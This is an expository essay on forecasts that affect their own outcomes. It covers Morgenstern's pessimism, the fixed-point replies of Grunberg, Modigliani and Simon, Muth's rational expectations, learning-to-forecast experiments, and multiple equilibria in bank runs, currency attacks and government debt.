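# Forecasts that change the economy: rational expectations, multiple equilibria and central bank projections

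## Can a forecast that changes the outcome still come true?

An economic forecast can change the thing it forecasts, because people read it and act on it. If a respected institute predicts a recession, firms may cancel investments and make a recession more likely. If it predicts a wheat shortage, farmers may plant more wheat and prevent one. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether a forecast can be correct when people react to it. The argument matters more now that central banks publish their own forecasts, partly to influence what households, firms and investors do.

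### What central banks do, and why expectations matter

A central bank is the public institution that manages a country's money, such as the Federal Reserve in the United States or the European Central Bank in the euro area. Its main tool is the policy rate, a very short-term interest rate that it controls and that commercial banks more or less pass on to their customers. A higher policy rate makes borrowing more expensive and saving more attractive, so people spend less and, after a year or more, prices rise more slowly. Many central banks have an inflation target, often 2 percent a year. Because rate changes take time to affect prices, a central bank has to set its rate based on where it thinks inflation is going, so it needs forecasts. A projection is a forecast that the bank publishes, such as one of inflation, output or its own policy rate.

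Expected inflation affects actual inflation. A union that expects prices to rise by 4 percent will ask for a raise of at least that much, and an employer who expects competitors to charge 4 percent more can grant the raise and put up prices to pay for it. Expected inflation also changes the real cost of a loan. A firm that borrows at 5 percent and expects 2 percent inflation expects to pay about 3 percent in real terms. If it comes to expect 4 percent inflation, that real cost falls to about 1 percent, and the firm has more reason to borrow and spend today.

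Expected interest rates work in a similar way. A lender who fixes a rate for two years has to consider the policy rate in both years. If the policy rate is 4 percent now and the lender expects 2 percent next year, a two-year loan will cost roughly 3 percent plus a margin. The rate on a fixed-rate mortgage taken out this month therefore depends partly on what lenders expect the central bank to decide later, and a believable projection of those decisions can change it.

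Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which the people concerned never see and so cannot react to, from public predictions, which can change what happens. The computer scientists Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use the word performativity for the causal influence of a prediction on its target. This influence can make a prediction come true or prove it wrong. In their examples, a video service predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which leads the visitor to click on it, and a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, which leads drivers to fill it.

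### Morgenstern's argument

Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, gave the pessimistic answer in his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"). He wrote it while at Harvard, where a commercial forecasting service used three curves, labelled A, B and C, to predict American business conditions. Some of his objections, if sound, would apply even to unpublished forecasts. *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (Leonard 2010) reports that he thought economic data were too few and too mixed for statistical induction, and that the mechanisms beneath prices were too irregular to yield more than loose laws.

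Morgenstern objected to published forecasts for a different reason. Unlike an astronomer's prediction, which has no effect on the stars, an economist's prediction creates expectations among the people it describes, and their reactions make it false. Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014) quotes his claim that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He thought revising the forecast to allow for these reactions would not help, because people would react to the revision too.

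Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. In the story, Holmes flees London on the train to Dover, with Moriarty behind him, and can get off early at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects Dover, Holmes should choose Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out and go to Canterbury, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern added that the problem gets worse with more than two people.

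This proves only that a forecaster who ignores the public's reaction will usually be wrong, which is less than Morgenstern wanted to prove. A forecaster who allows for the reaction may find a number that stays right after everyone has responded to it, and Morgenstern gave no reason to think that such a number never exists. Holmes and Moriarty are also an unusually hard case, because each wants what the other is trying to prevent. Some forecasts do meet that kind of resistance. Ludwig von Mises observed in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that people often consult soothsayers because they hope to avoid what the soothsayers foretell. But few people who read an inflation projection want to make it false.

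### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The replies came in 1954, from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and, separately, from Herbert Simon on elections. Both start from what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the response function. Write f for the published forecast and y for what then happens. The response function R is the rule that gives the outcome produced by each forecast:

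y = R(f)

A public forecast f comes true when f = R(f), where R(f) is the outcome that results from publishing f. Such a forecast is a fixed point of R.

Suppose that inflation in percent equals 1 plus half of the central bank's forecast, so that R(f) = 1 + 0.5f. The 1 represents cost pressures that raise prices regardless of what anyone expects, and the 0.5 represents how strongly firms and unions respond to the forecast. If the bank forecasts 4 percent, inflation is 1 + 2 = 3 percent, one point below the forecast. A forecast of 2 percent leads to inflation of 1 + 1 = 2 percent, so it comes true. Solving f = 1 + 0.5f shows that 2 percent is the only forecast that does.

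A self-fulfilling forecast is one whose publication moves the outcome towards it, and a self-defeating forecast is one whose publication moves the outcome away from it. A self-fulfilling forecast can therefore still be wrong. Suppose, in the same case, that inflation would have been 2 percent with no forecast, and that publishing a forecast of 4 percent raises it to 3 percent. The forecast is self-fulfilling because it moved inflation towards 4 percent, but it is still one percentage point too high.

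*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out Grunberg and Modigliani's model of the market for a single commodity, in which the price depends on what suppliers expect it to be, and their expectation depends on the forecast. In such a market, publishing a correct private prediction can make it wrong. Suppose the price of a tonne of wheat is 150 minus half the price that farmers expect, because farmers who expect a high price plant more and drive it down. Without a published forecast, they expect last year's price of 120, and the harvest sells at 90. A forecaster who understands the market can therefore correctly predict 90 in private. But if farmers read that forecast and believe it, they plant less and the price is 105. A published forecast of 100 would come true if farmers believed it, but it would be wrong as a private prediction, because the price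 would then be 90.

Simon studied how polls can draw voters towards the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or away from them (an underdog effect). Suppose a candidate would get 58 percent of the vote if the published forecast were an even split, but loses a quarter of a point to sympathy for the rival for each point of forecast support above 50. If a pollster publishes 58, the candidate will get 56. A forecast of 56.4 will be correct, because 58 minus a quarter of 6.4 is 56.4. If the candidate instead gains a quarter of a point for each forecast point above 50, the correct forecast is about 60.7.

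One could object that straight-line responses are rigged to give an answer. The achievement of the 1954 papers was to show that the shape hardly matters, as long as the response is continuous (it has no jumps) and the outcome stays within fixed bounds. For a single outcome the proof takes a few lines. Rescale so that forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and look at the gap between them:

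g(f) = R(f) − f

At f = 0 the gap g is R(0), which cannot be negative, and at f = 1 it is R(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Since R is continuous, so is g, and by the intermediate value theorem g must equal zero at some f from 0 to 1. At that point R(f) = f, and the forecast comes true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a pencil line. Nobody can draw a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, staying inside the square and never lifting the pencil, without touching the diagonal, where forecast and outcome agree. For several outcomes at once, such as inflation and unemployment, Brouwer's fixed point theorem gives the same result.

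The bounds are necessary. If inflation came out one point above the forecast, however high the forecast, no forecast could be right, even though the response would be smooth. The line may also touch the diagonal more than once, in which case any of several forecasts would come true.

The result is that a correct forecast exists, whether or not trial and error leads to it. The philosopher Roger Buck read it as showing that the corrections in Morgenstern's endless chain eventually die out, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had mistaken the nature of their theorem. In the wheat market, a forecaster who publishes 90, sees a price of 105, publishes 105, sees 97.5 and carries on will close in on 100. But if farmers respond more strongly to the forecast, so that the price is 250 minus one and a half times what they expect, the same procedure gives 90, 115,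 77.5, 133.75, and swings ever wider. A forecast of 100 would still come true in that market, since 250 minus 150 is 100.

The forecaster still has to find the correct forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction, meaning that whoever understands the system well enough to forecast it in secret can also forecast it in public. Palacio-Vera objects that a public forecaster must also know the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the inflation example, suppose that people would expect 3 percent without a published forecast, and that they now expect a rate halfway between 3 percent and the bank's figure. The correct forecast is then about 2.33 percent instead of 2. A central bank that misjudges its own credibility will publish the wrong number even if its model of the economy is perfect.

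Palacio-Vera also finds that the obstacle depends on how people behave. If many people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers choosing a road might, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many will believe it. When nearly everyone copies what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, the forecaster mainly needs to be believed, and a forecast that everybody believes can come true even though no correct private prediction was possible. Seven years after the 1954 papers, John Muth took a different approach with the hypothesis of rational expectations, under which people's expectations already agree with the relevant economic theory, so a public prediction would change little.

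### When the response jumps

Ordinary policies can violate continuity. Suppose that a bank has a 90 percent chance of failing without help and a 10 percent chance if the government steps in, and that the government steps in whenever a trusted forecaster puts the chance of failure at 50 percent or more. Any forecast below 50 percent leaves the true chance at 90 percent, and any forecast of 50 percent or more lowers it to 10 percent, so no forecast can be right. In the picture with the square, the line jumps over the diagonal at 50 percent instead of crossing it.

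The problem would disappear if the government responded less mechanically. Suppose the chance of a rescue rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 40 percent to certainty at 60 percent. A forecast of 50 percent then gives a rescue an even chance, so the chance of failure is halfway between 90 and 10 percent, which is 50 percent, and the forecast is correct. A little discretion or uncertainty about the threshold is enough to make a correct forecast possible again. The problem remains when the government announces the threshold in advance and follows it exactly.

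The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon's proof wrongly treated votes as continuous variables, when they come in whole numbers. He also doubted that pure mathematics could establish what is possible in the world, and he thought the proof redundant because pollsters had already published election forecasts that came true. The dispute continued in the late 1990s, when Simon (1997) returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* and the cosmologist John Barrow wrote to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Barrow was replying to the economist Steven Durlauf, who had complained that this objection missed the point about self-consistent prediction.

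Aubert and Barrow are right about the mathematics, and a single voter who always does the reverse of the forecast is enough to prove it. For a large electorate, though, the unavoidable error is small. Suppose there are a million voters, and changing the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than nine. A forecast of zero cannot be too high, and a forecast of a million cannot be too low. As the forecast rises from zero to a million, then, either some forecast is exactly right or one is too low and the next is too high. In the second case the two errors add up to at most ten votes, so one of the two forecasts misses by five at most. The error can be large if a small change in the forecast makes the result jump, which is most likely when the outcome depends on one decision by one body, such as a finance ministry or a central bank.

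Aubert's complaint about mathematics and facts also seems fair, though limited. The theorem refutes the claim that public prediction is impossible in principle, but it assumes that people respond without jumps, and only observation can show whether actual people do.

*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) takes up Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of general exchange under uncertainty, in which people trade many goods at once without knowing everything that bears on their value. Jordan found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data. A plausible explanation is that a forecast built on rich data also reveals something about the data, and traders respond to that information as well as to the predicted value. So a correct forecast can be impossible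 even without a contrived rescue rule. But Jordan's result that a correct prediction may not exist is much weaker than Morgenstern's claim that one never does.

### Accuracy on average

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, drops the continuity assumption and still reaches a positive answer. The theorem covers any outcome within known bounds and any response to the forecast, however abrupt, and the forecaster does not need to know the response function beforehand. In one of Perdomo's motivating cases, school counsellors give extra attention to pupils whose predicted probabilities fall below a cut-off, so the response jumps at that point, as it does in the bank rescue.

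The price is a weaker idea of accuracy. Perdomo lets the forecaster randomise and asks only that the errors cancel out on average, across a chosen set of checks. Let p be the forecast that the forecaster publishes, y the outcome, and x whatever is known about the case in advance. Each check is a function c(x, p) that weights some cases more than others. The forecasts pass if, for every check in the set,

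| average of c(x, p) × (y − p) | ≤ ε

where ε is a small margin of error. If the only check is c = 1, the condition is that the average forecast match the average outcome, which Perdomo identifies as the standard that Simon and Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind. Adding a check that counts only small banks requires the forecasts to be right on average among small banks too. Computer scientists call this stricter property multicalibration.

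To achieve this, the forecaster publishes forecasts for n rounds and observes what follows each one. An algorithm chooses each forecast to keep the running totals of weighted errors small, whatever the outcomes. The forecaster ends up with n prediction rules, one from each round, and picks one at random for each new case. With good algorithms the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many rounds halve it. The rate is the same in ordinary statistical learning, where forecasts don't affect outcomes. A school district with thousands of pupils can collect rounds quickly, but a central bank that publishes four projections a year would need 25 years to collect a hundred, and the theorem assumes that outcomes respond to forecasts in the same way throughout.

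In the bank rescue example, a forecaster can be accurate on average but wrong at each published number. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin for each troubled bank and publishes a 50 percent chance of failure on heads and 49.9 percent on tails. A forecast of 50 percent prompts a rescue, which leaves the bank with a 10 percent chance of failure. A forecast of 49.9 percent prompts no rescue, and the chance of failure is 90 percent. Over many banks, the average forecast is 49.95 percent and about half the banks fail, but the failure rate is one in ten after a forecast of 50 percent and nine in ten after a forecast of 49.9 percent. The guarantees that Perdomo works out in detail cover checks that vary continuously with the published number, and such checks treat 49.9 and 50 almost identically. A check that counted only forecasts of 50 percent or more would expose the error, however the forecaster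 randomised. So "always achievable" is true of accuracy on average, and the older finding that no single probability is right still stands.

Perdomo acknowledges that such forecasts are often undesirable, and gives an example. An event happens with a probability one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no fixed forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and slightly more will pass every continuous check, but in effect gives every case even odds. The average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecaster who always published zero would see the event happen one time in a hundred, for an average squared error of 0.01. The first forecaster could not learn this from the record, because 50 percent is the best prediction for the outcomes that forecasts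 near 50 percent produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare that position to an echo chamber.

Forecasters can also be accurate on average while doing harm. The forecaster who tosses a coin for each troubled bank has an excellent record, but half the banks fail. A colleague who published a 50 percent chance of failure every time would overstate the danger fivefold and never be right. Yet leaving aside the cost of the rescues, the result would be better, because only one bank in ten would fail.

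## What do rational expectations assume, and how would people reach them?

In the previous section's wheat market, a forecaster had to find the one price that would come true after farmers had read the forecast. John Muth's theory in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961) has no such forecaster. He proposed that firms' own expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory".

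Muth's example is a crop that takes a season to grow and that nobody can store. Farmers have to plant before they know the price, so they go by the price they expect, written pᵉ. At a market price of p, buyers want a − bp tonnes. Farmers supply c × pᵉ tonnes. The letters a, b and c stand for fixed positive numbers, and the price settles where the two amounts are equal:

a − bp = c × pᵉ, so p = (a − c × pᵉ)/b

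This is a response function like those of 1954, with the farmers' shared expectation in place of a published forecast. Its slope, −c/b, is negative. The farmers' expectation is rational if it equals the price that results from it. Writing p for pᵉ gives a − bp = cp, and therefore

p = a/(b + c)

With a = 300, b = 2 and c = 1, the market price is 150 minus half the expected price, as in the earlier wheat market. The rational expectation is 300/3 = 100, and at that price buyers want the 100 tonnes that farmers have grown. Economists call this a rational expectations equilibrium, a state of a model in which people's expectations match the outcome the model produces when they act on them.

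The fixed point is the same as in 1954, but Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster had to calculate and publish it, whereas Muth's farmers already expect it. If farmers expect 100 from the start, the correct private and public predictions are both 100, and publishing the number changes nothing. Muth allowed one exception, for a prediction based on inside information. If Muth is right and only one equilibrium exists, a central bank's projection can move the economy only by giving people new information, which might include what the bank intends to do.

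Muth's hypothesis does not require farmers to solve equations, agree with each other or always be right. If an unexpected frost destroys 30 tonnes of wheat, the price rises to (300 − 100 + 30)/2 = 115. Every farmer who expected 100 was wrong, but nobody could have made a better forecast. Muth also allowed for individual farmers who expect too high or too low a price, since their mistakes nearly cancel out in the total harvest as long as the mistakes are not strongly correlated.

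Muth's main argument was that an economist whose model predicted prices much better than farmers did could make money by speculating, running a farm or selling the forecasts, until the advantage disappeared. He also compared the hypothesis with an older theory in which farmers expect last season's price. That theory implies that prices swing from high to low with each production period, but Ronald Coase and Ronald Fowler had observed in 1935 that the cycles in hog prices were too long to fit. Later evidence is less favourable to Muth. Hommes (2011), in *The heterogeneous expectations hypothesis*, cites an estimate by Jean-Paul Chavas that about 47 percent of American beef producers used the last price, 35 percent used a statistical rule based on past prices, and 18 percent had rational expectations.

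### When policy changes expectations

If an ordinary frost raised the price to 115, farmers should expect 100 again the next year. If the cause was a soil disease that will destroy 30 tonnes every year, the rational expectation is (300 + 30)/3 = 110, so they should raise their forecast by two-thirds of the surprise. Muth showed that when every shock is permanent, rational farmers revise their forecast by the fraction b/(b + c) of their last error. Economists had long used such rules, called adaptive expectations, but had treated the fraction as a fixed habit.

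A statistician who studies these farmers during years of soil disease might find that they reliably adjust by two-thirds. If the government then starts a programme that clears up each outbreak before the next planting, the farmers would have no reason to adjust to the same surprise. The statistician's equation would no longer predict their behaviour, just when the government wants to use it to judge the programme.

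Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) made this a general objection to the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The equations in such a model summarise people's decisions. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and what they expect depends on the policy in force. A change of policy will therefore change the equations. In the notation of the previous section, a new policy can change the response function R.

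One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. A firm that expects the credit to end next year has a strong reason to buy now, but the standard method treated any credit as permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. He calculated that introducing it would raise the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would lower the figure somewhat.

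Another example was the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, sellers who see their own price rise cannot tell at once whether all prices are rising, so they produce more when inflation is unexpectedly high. Higher inflation therefore goes with higher output in the data. But if the government aims for permanently higher inflation, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears.

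A model with this flaw can still predict the next few quarters well, and Lucas accepted that his argument was only occasionally important for short-term forecasting. But a good forecasting record under the old policy is no evidence that the model can predict the effects of a new one. The size of the error is an empirical matter, and Keynesian economists questioned whether the critique explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s.

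Lucas thought that if a government changes policy without explanation, people will work out the change slowly and unpredictably. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must explain the policy to them. This was an early argument for the kind of openness that central banks later adopted.

### Learning from past prices

None of this explains how farmers come to expect 100. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, complained that economists were "strangely vague" about it. He also doubted that competition would lead farmers to this forecast, since it drives out those with worse forecasts only if better ones are not too costly or difficult to make.

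The simplest rule, which economists call naive expectations, is to expect last year's price. Prices then follow the same path as when a forecaster keeps publishing the latest price. Each year's distance from equilibrium is −c/b times the previous year's, so the swings die out if c is smaller than b and grow if c is larger. If c equals b, the market keeps alternating between two prices. With a = 400 and b = c = 2, for example, farmers who start by expecting 120 get 80, then 120, then 80 again.

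Farmers who average all the prices they have seen do much better. The table uses the market from the previous section in which price swings kept widening, with a = 500, b = 2 and c = 3. The equilibrium price is again 100, and farmers expect a price of 120 in the first year.

| Year | Expected price (naive) | Actual price (naive) | Expected price (averaging) | Actual price (averaging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
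| 1 | 120 | 70 | 120 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 145 | 70 | 145 |
| 3 | 145 | 32.5 | 107.5 | 88.8 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 201.3 | 101.3 | 98.1 |
| 5 | 201.3 | below zero | 100.5 | 99.3 |

By the fifth year the naive farmers have planted so much that the model no longer makes sense, while those who average past prices are within one point of equilibrium. Averaging works because after t years a farmer moves the forecast by only 1/t of the latest error. These steps shrink slowly enough to correct a bad first forecast but fast enough for the forecast to settle.

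Economists have a general test, called expectational stability, for whether this kind of learning leads to a rational expectations equilibrium. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, credits the name to George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja. In the test, people start with a shared expectation slightly away from the fixed point and revise it in small steps towards the outcome it produces. The equilibrium is stable under learning if these steps lead back to the fixed point.

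For a straight-line response R(f) = m + s × f, with fixed point f\*, the direction of each step depends on the gap between outcome and expectation:

R(f) − f = (1 − s) × (f\* − f)

If the slope s is below 1, the outcome always lies on the same side of the expectation as the fixed point, so small steps towards the outcome lead towards the fixed point. If s is above 1, they lead away from it. In Muth's market s is −c/b, which is always below 1, so the equilibrium is stable under small steps however strongly farmers respond. Naive expectations converge only if s is between −1 and 1. An economy in which inflation equals 1.2 times expected inflation minus 0.4 meets neither condition. Its fixed point is 2 percent, but if people expect 3 percent, inflation is 3.2 percent, and they raise their expectation further above the fixed point.

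Passing the test does not guarantee that people would reach rational expectations in practice. As Moll points out, the results describe what happens after unlimited time, need fairly strong assumptions and can be fragile. They also assume a particular way of learning, and whether people learn that way is an empirical question.

### Predicting prices in the laboratory

Hommes, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, surveys experiments designed for this purpose. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants' only task is to predict a price each period, and they earn more the closer they get. A computer trades on their predictions, as if each participant were advising a producer or an investor, and the price depends on the average prediction. Participants know roughly how the market works and see past prices and their own past predictions, but not the equations or each other's predictions.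 No central bank makes announcements in the experiments described here.

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2006), in *Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback*, set up 13 such markets, with six students in each, and ran them for 50 periods. Six markets had negative feedback, like Muth's, so that higher predictions led to a lower price. The other seven had positive feedback, as in a stock market where investors who expect a higher price buy more and push it up. Apart from small random disturbances, the rules were:

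- negative feedback: price = 20/21 × (123 − average prediction)
- positive feedback: price = 20/21 × (average prediction + 3)

The fixed point is 60 in both cases. The slopes are −20/21 and +20/21, so both equilibria are stable under learning and would be stable even under naive expectations.

The markets with negative feedback behaved much as Muth would have predicted. After a turbulent start the price settled near 60, and after the learning phase average prices in all six markets were statistically indistinguishable from the rational expectations value. In most markets with positive feedback, the price swung slowly around 60, and in some it came close to 60 only towards the end. Yet participants in these markets, who could not see each other's predictions, came to agree with each other sooner than those in the negative feedback markets.

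The size of the errors helps to explain this. If everyone predicts 80, the price is about 41 under negative feedback, an error of 39, and about 79 under positive feedback, an error of only one. Under positive feedback, participants who are paid for accuracy therefore have almost no reason to change their forecast, even though it is 20 points above the equilibrium price of 60. Someone who knew the equilibrium price and predicted it would earn less than the others. Under negative feedback, participants earn more by disagreeing with a mistaken majority, and this brings the price back to equilibrium.

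Heemeijer and colleagues could describe the predictions of 71 of the 78 students with simple linear rules based on recent prices and predictions. With positive feedback, many students extrapolated the latest trend, which carried the price past 60 and then back again. Their errors were strongly correlated. Muth had set aside this case when he said that individual mistakes would nearly cancel out.

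The experiment does not show that positive feedback always has this effect, because its slope of 20/21 is very close to 1. With a slope of one half, a shared prediction of 80 would give a price of 70, an error that participants would notice. The slope also affects how fast people could learn. Without random disturbances, participants who averaged all past prices in these positive feedback markets would still have had about four-fifths of their initial error after 50 periods. So an equilibrium can be stable under learning but take too long to reach in practice.

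*Bubble Formation and (In)Efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and Optimise Experiments*, by Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz, compared three versions of an experimental asset market, in which participants only forecast the price, only chose how much to buy or sell, or did both. The price strayed from its fundamental value (what the asset's earnings justify) in all three versions, and it strayed further when people traded. In some large, recurring bubbles it reached three times that value. Bao and Hommes (2015), in *When Speculators Meet Constructors*, built an experimental housing market. Construction can provide negative feedback in such a market because builders respond to high prices by adding houses. When the supply of houses could not respond, participants followed trends and produced large bubbles and crashes.

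### Can people forecast what economists can barely compute?

Muth's farmers need to know only one average price. Moll argues that rational expectations become implausible in models where people differ in income and wealth, which are now common in macroeconomics. For example, a household may want to predict interest rates before taking out a mortgage. Future rates depend on how much everyone will save and borrow, which depends on how wealth is distributed. Two economies with the same interest rate today can have different rates later if their wealth is distributed differently. A household with rational expectations would therefore have to forecast the whole distribution of wealth, even though it cares only about the interest rate.

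A computer model may represent that distribution with 100,000 numbers. Even with the best available methods, economists struggle to solve the resulting problem, which mathematicians have nicknamed the "Monster equation". Moll does not believe that ordinary households solve it. These calculations also take researchers so much effort that they can study financial crises only in very simplified models.

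Muth could reply that he never supposed people did the calculations. The farmers who averaged past prices knew nothing about supply and demand, and they reached the right price anyway. But this reply works only where a simple rule leads to the equilibrium. In Moll's models, a household that looks only at past interest rates leaves out information that matters, so its forecasts may be useful but will not in general be rational.

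Rational expectations are most defensible as a benchmark. Any fixed rule about how people form expectations implies mistakes, and under some policy those mistakes will be large, regular and easy to correct. For example, naive farmers in the market where b equals c would expect a price of 120 and get 80 every second year, indefinitely. A policy that works only if people never notice such a pattern is risky, and economists can check whether a policy depends on this by assuming rational expectations. Moll quotes Thomas Sargent's remark that there are infinitely many ways to be wrong and only one way to be correct. Assuming rational expectations therefore also prevents economists from choosing whatever beliefs make a model fit.

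Moll accepts much of this. He wants models in which people forecast prices directly. These models should be easier to solve and agree with what surveys show about expectations, and beliefs in them should respond to changes in policy, as Lucas demanded. In stable conditions with a long record of prices, he would also require beliefs to be approximately right, so the two sides nearly agree about such cases.

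They differ most over unfamiliar events, such as Moll's examples of the Covid pandemic and the housing boom of the 2000s. The benchmark has its weakest support for such events because people have had no chance to learn from repetition. The same is true when a central bank tries a policy for the first time. The laboratory results suggest that shared errors can then last a long time if the outcome largely follows what people expect.

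## When can more than one forecast come true?

Only one forecast could come true in each of the previous section's markets, because the outcome was a straight-line response to what people expected. On a graph of outcome against forecast, the two agree along the diagonal, and a straight line crosses the diagonal at most once unless it lies along it. A response that curves or jumps can cross it several times. Economists call this multiple equilibria, meaning that two or more expectations would each prove correct if everyone held them.

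Two forecasts can both be correct only if moving from the lower to the higher one raises the outcome by the same amount. The slope of the outcome's response to the forecast must therefore average 1 over that range. Muth's wheat market can never have two correct forecasts, because a higher expected price there lowers the actual price. Multiple correct forecasts are most likely where people gain by doing what they expect others to do.

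### One bank, two correct forecasts

The standard example is the bank run, which Diamond and Dybvig modelled in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). Suppose 100 people each deposit 1 in a bank, which lends the money out. A loan of 1 returns 1.5 if the bank waits until it matures, but only 1 if the bank calls it in early. Any depositor may withdraw 1.1 early, and those who wait share whatever the bank has at the end. Twenty depositors turn out to need their money early. The other 80 can wait, and will if waiting pays more than 1.1.

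If only those 20 withdraw, the bank calls in loans worth 22. The remaining 78 grow to 117, so each of the 80 who waited gets about 1.46. If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank can raise only 100 by calling in every loan. It pays 90 people in full, and anyone who waited gets nothing. A depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw is therefore better off withdrawing too.

| Published forecast of withdrawals | Payment for waiting if the forecast is right | Actual withdrawals |
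|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.46 | 20 |
| 50 | 1.35 | 20 |
| 72 | 1.11 | 20 |
| 73 | 1.09 | 100 |
| 90 | 0.15 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The forecasts of 20 and 100 come true, and every other forecast is wrong. Depositors who believe a forecast of 50 still prefer to wait, and a forecast of 80 sets off a run by all 100. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives a formula for the tipping point. If the bank pays e early and its loans return L when they mature, depositors run once they expect the share withdrawing to exceed

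(L − e) / (e × (L − 1)) = (1.5 − 1.1) / (1.1 × 0.5) = 0.727

In this example, the response jumps upwards at the tipping point, so there is a correct forecast on either side of it. In the bank rescue described earlier, the response jumped downwards, so no forecast could be correct.

More than one forecast can also come true when withdrawals respond smoothly to expectations. Suppose the 80 patient depositors want different margins of safety, so the most nervous leave when they expect 30 withdrawals and the calmest when they expect 70. Within that range, each extra expected withdrawal leads to two more actual withdrawals. Forecasts of 20 and 100 still come true, and so does 40. But the equilibrium at 40 is unstable under learning, because expecting 41 withdrawals leads to 42, and expecting 39 leads to 38.

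Suppose a forecaster understands this bank perfectly and everyone believes what she publishes. If she forecasts that 20 people will try to withdraw, 20 will. If she forecasts 100, everyone will. Either forecast would be exactly right, but depositors would receive 139 in total in the first case and 100 in the second. When several forecasts would come true, a forecaster with this much influence can't use accuracy to choose among them and needs some other criterion, such as how the forecast will affect depositors. Even if she keeps her prediction private, understanding the bank's finances isn't enough to make it, because the outcome depends on what depositors already expect of each other.

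The bank takes this risk to provide a kind of insurance. People who made the loans themselves would get 1 if they needed money early and 1.5 if they didn't, or 1.40 on average. Without a run, the bank's depositors get 1.39 on average, but those who need money early get 1.1 instead of 1. If the bank paid only 1 for early withdrawals, waiting would always pay 1.5 and nobody would have a reason to run, but the bank would provide no insurance. Diamond and Dybvig show that any early payment above 1 makes a run possible.

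Diamond and Dybvig also describe ways to get rid of the bad equilibrium. If the bank promises to stop paying after the twentieth withdrawal, those who wait get 1.46 whatever the others do, so only a forecast of 20 withdrawals comes true. If depositors believe the promise, nobody runs and the bank doesn't have to turn anyone away. The promise works less well when the number of people who really need their money varies, since the bank may then turn some of them away. For that case, Diamond and Dybvig recommend government deposit insurance, because a government can use taxes to back its guarantee.

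### Currencies and government debt

A speculative attack on a currency can follow the same logic. Suppose a government holds its currency at 100 cents, and the currency would fall to θ cents without this support. θ (theta) lies between 0 and 100 and measures the strength of the economy. Speculators can borrow the currency, sell it at 100 cents and buy it back after a fall. This trade costs them 10 cents per unit. If θ is below 20, the government stops supporting the currency whatever the speculators do. Otherwise it stops only if at least half of them sell.

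Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, divide such cases into three ranges, which they credit to the economist Maurice Obstfeld. With the numbers above, the ranges are:

- θ below 20: the currency is unstable and falls even without an attack.
- θ from 20 to 90: the currency is ripe for attack. It falls if speculators expect it to fall, and it holds if they expect it to hold.
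- θ above 90: the currency is stable, because even a successful attack would gain speculators less than the 10 cents it costs.

Morris and Shin write that, by most accounts, Europe's system of linked exchange rates was vulnerable to attack for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before it fell. A theory with two equilibria allows for an attack at any point in those periods but cannot explain why each attack came when it did.

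Guillermo Calvo applied similar reasoning to government debt in 1988. Suppose that a government borrows 100 for a year and can raise at most 110 to repay it, and that its lenders want 103 back. If they expect full repayment, they charge 3 percent. The government can raise the 103 it then owes, so it repays in full, as they expected. If they expect it to default and pay only 80 percent of what it owes, they charge 28.75 percent, because 80 percent of 128.75 is 103. The government cannot raise 128.75, so it defaults, as they expected.

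### Sunspots

Depositors, speculators and lenders need some way to settle on the same expectation when several are possible. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that almost anything everyone can see might lead them to one, including "a negative government forecast, or even sunspots". Economists call a signal a sunspot if it has no bearing on preferences, resources or technology but still affects outcomes because people expect it to. In *Sunspot Equilibrium*, Shell (2007) explains the name as a joke about William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who tried to link business cycles to solar activity.

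Unlike news about fundamentals (preferences, resources and technologies), a sunspot affects the economy only because people expect it to. A frost makes the harvest smaller even if no trader hears about it. But suppose depositors run on a bank whenever a coin tossed on television lands heads. If they all ignored the coin, it would have no effect. As long as they all expect each other to follow it, each is right to run on heads and stay calm on tails. If heads were rare enough, people would still deposit money in a bank they knew was exposed to such runs.

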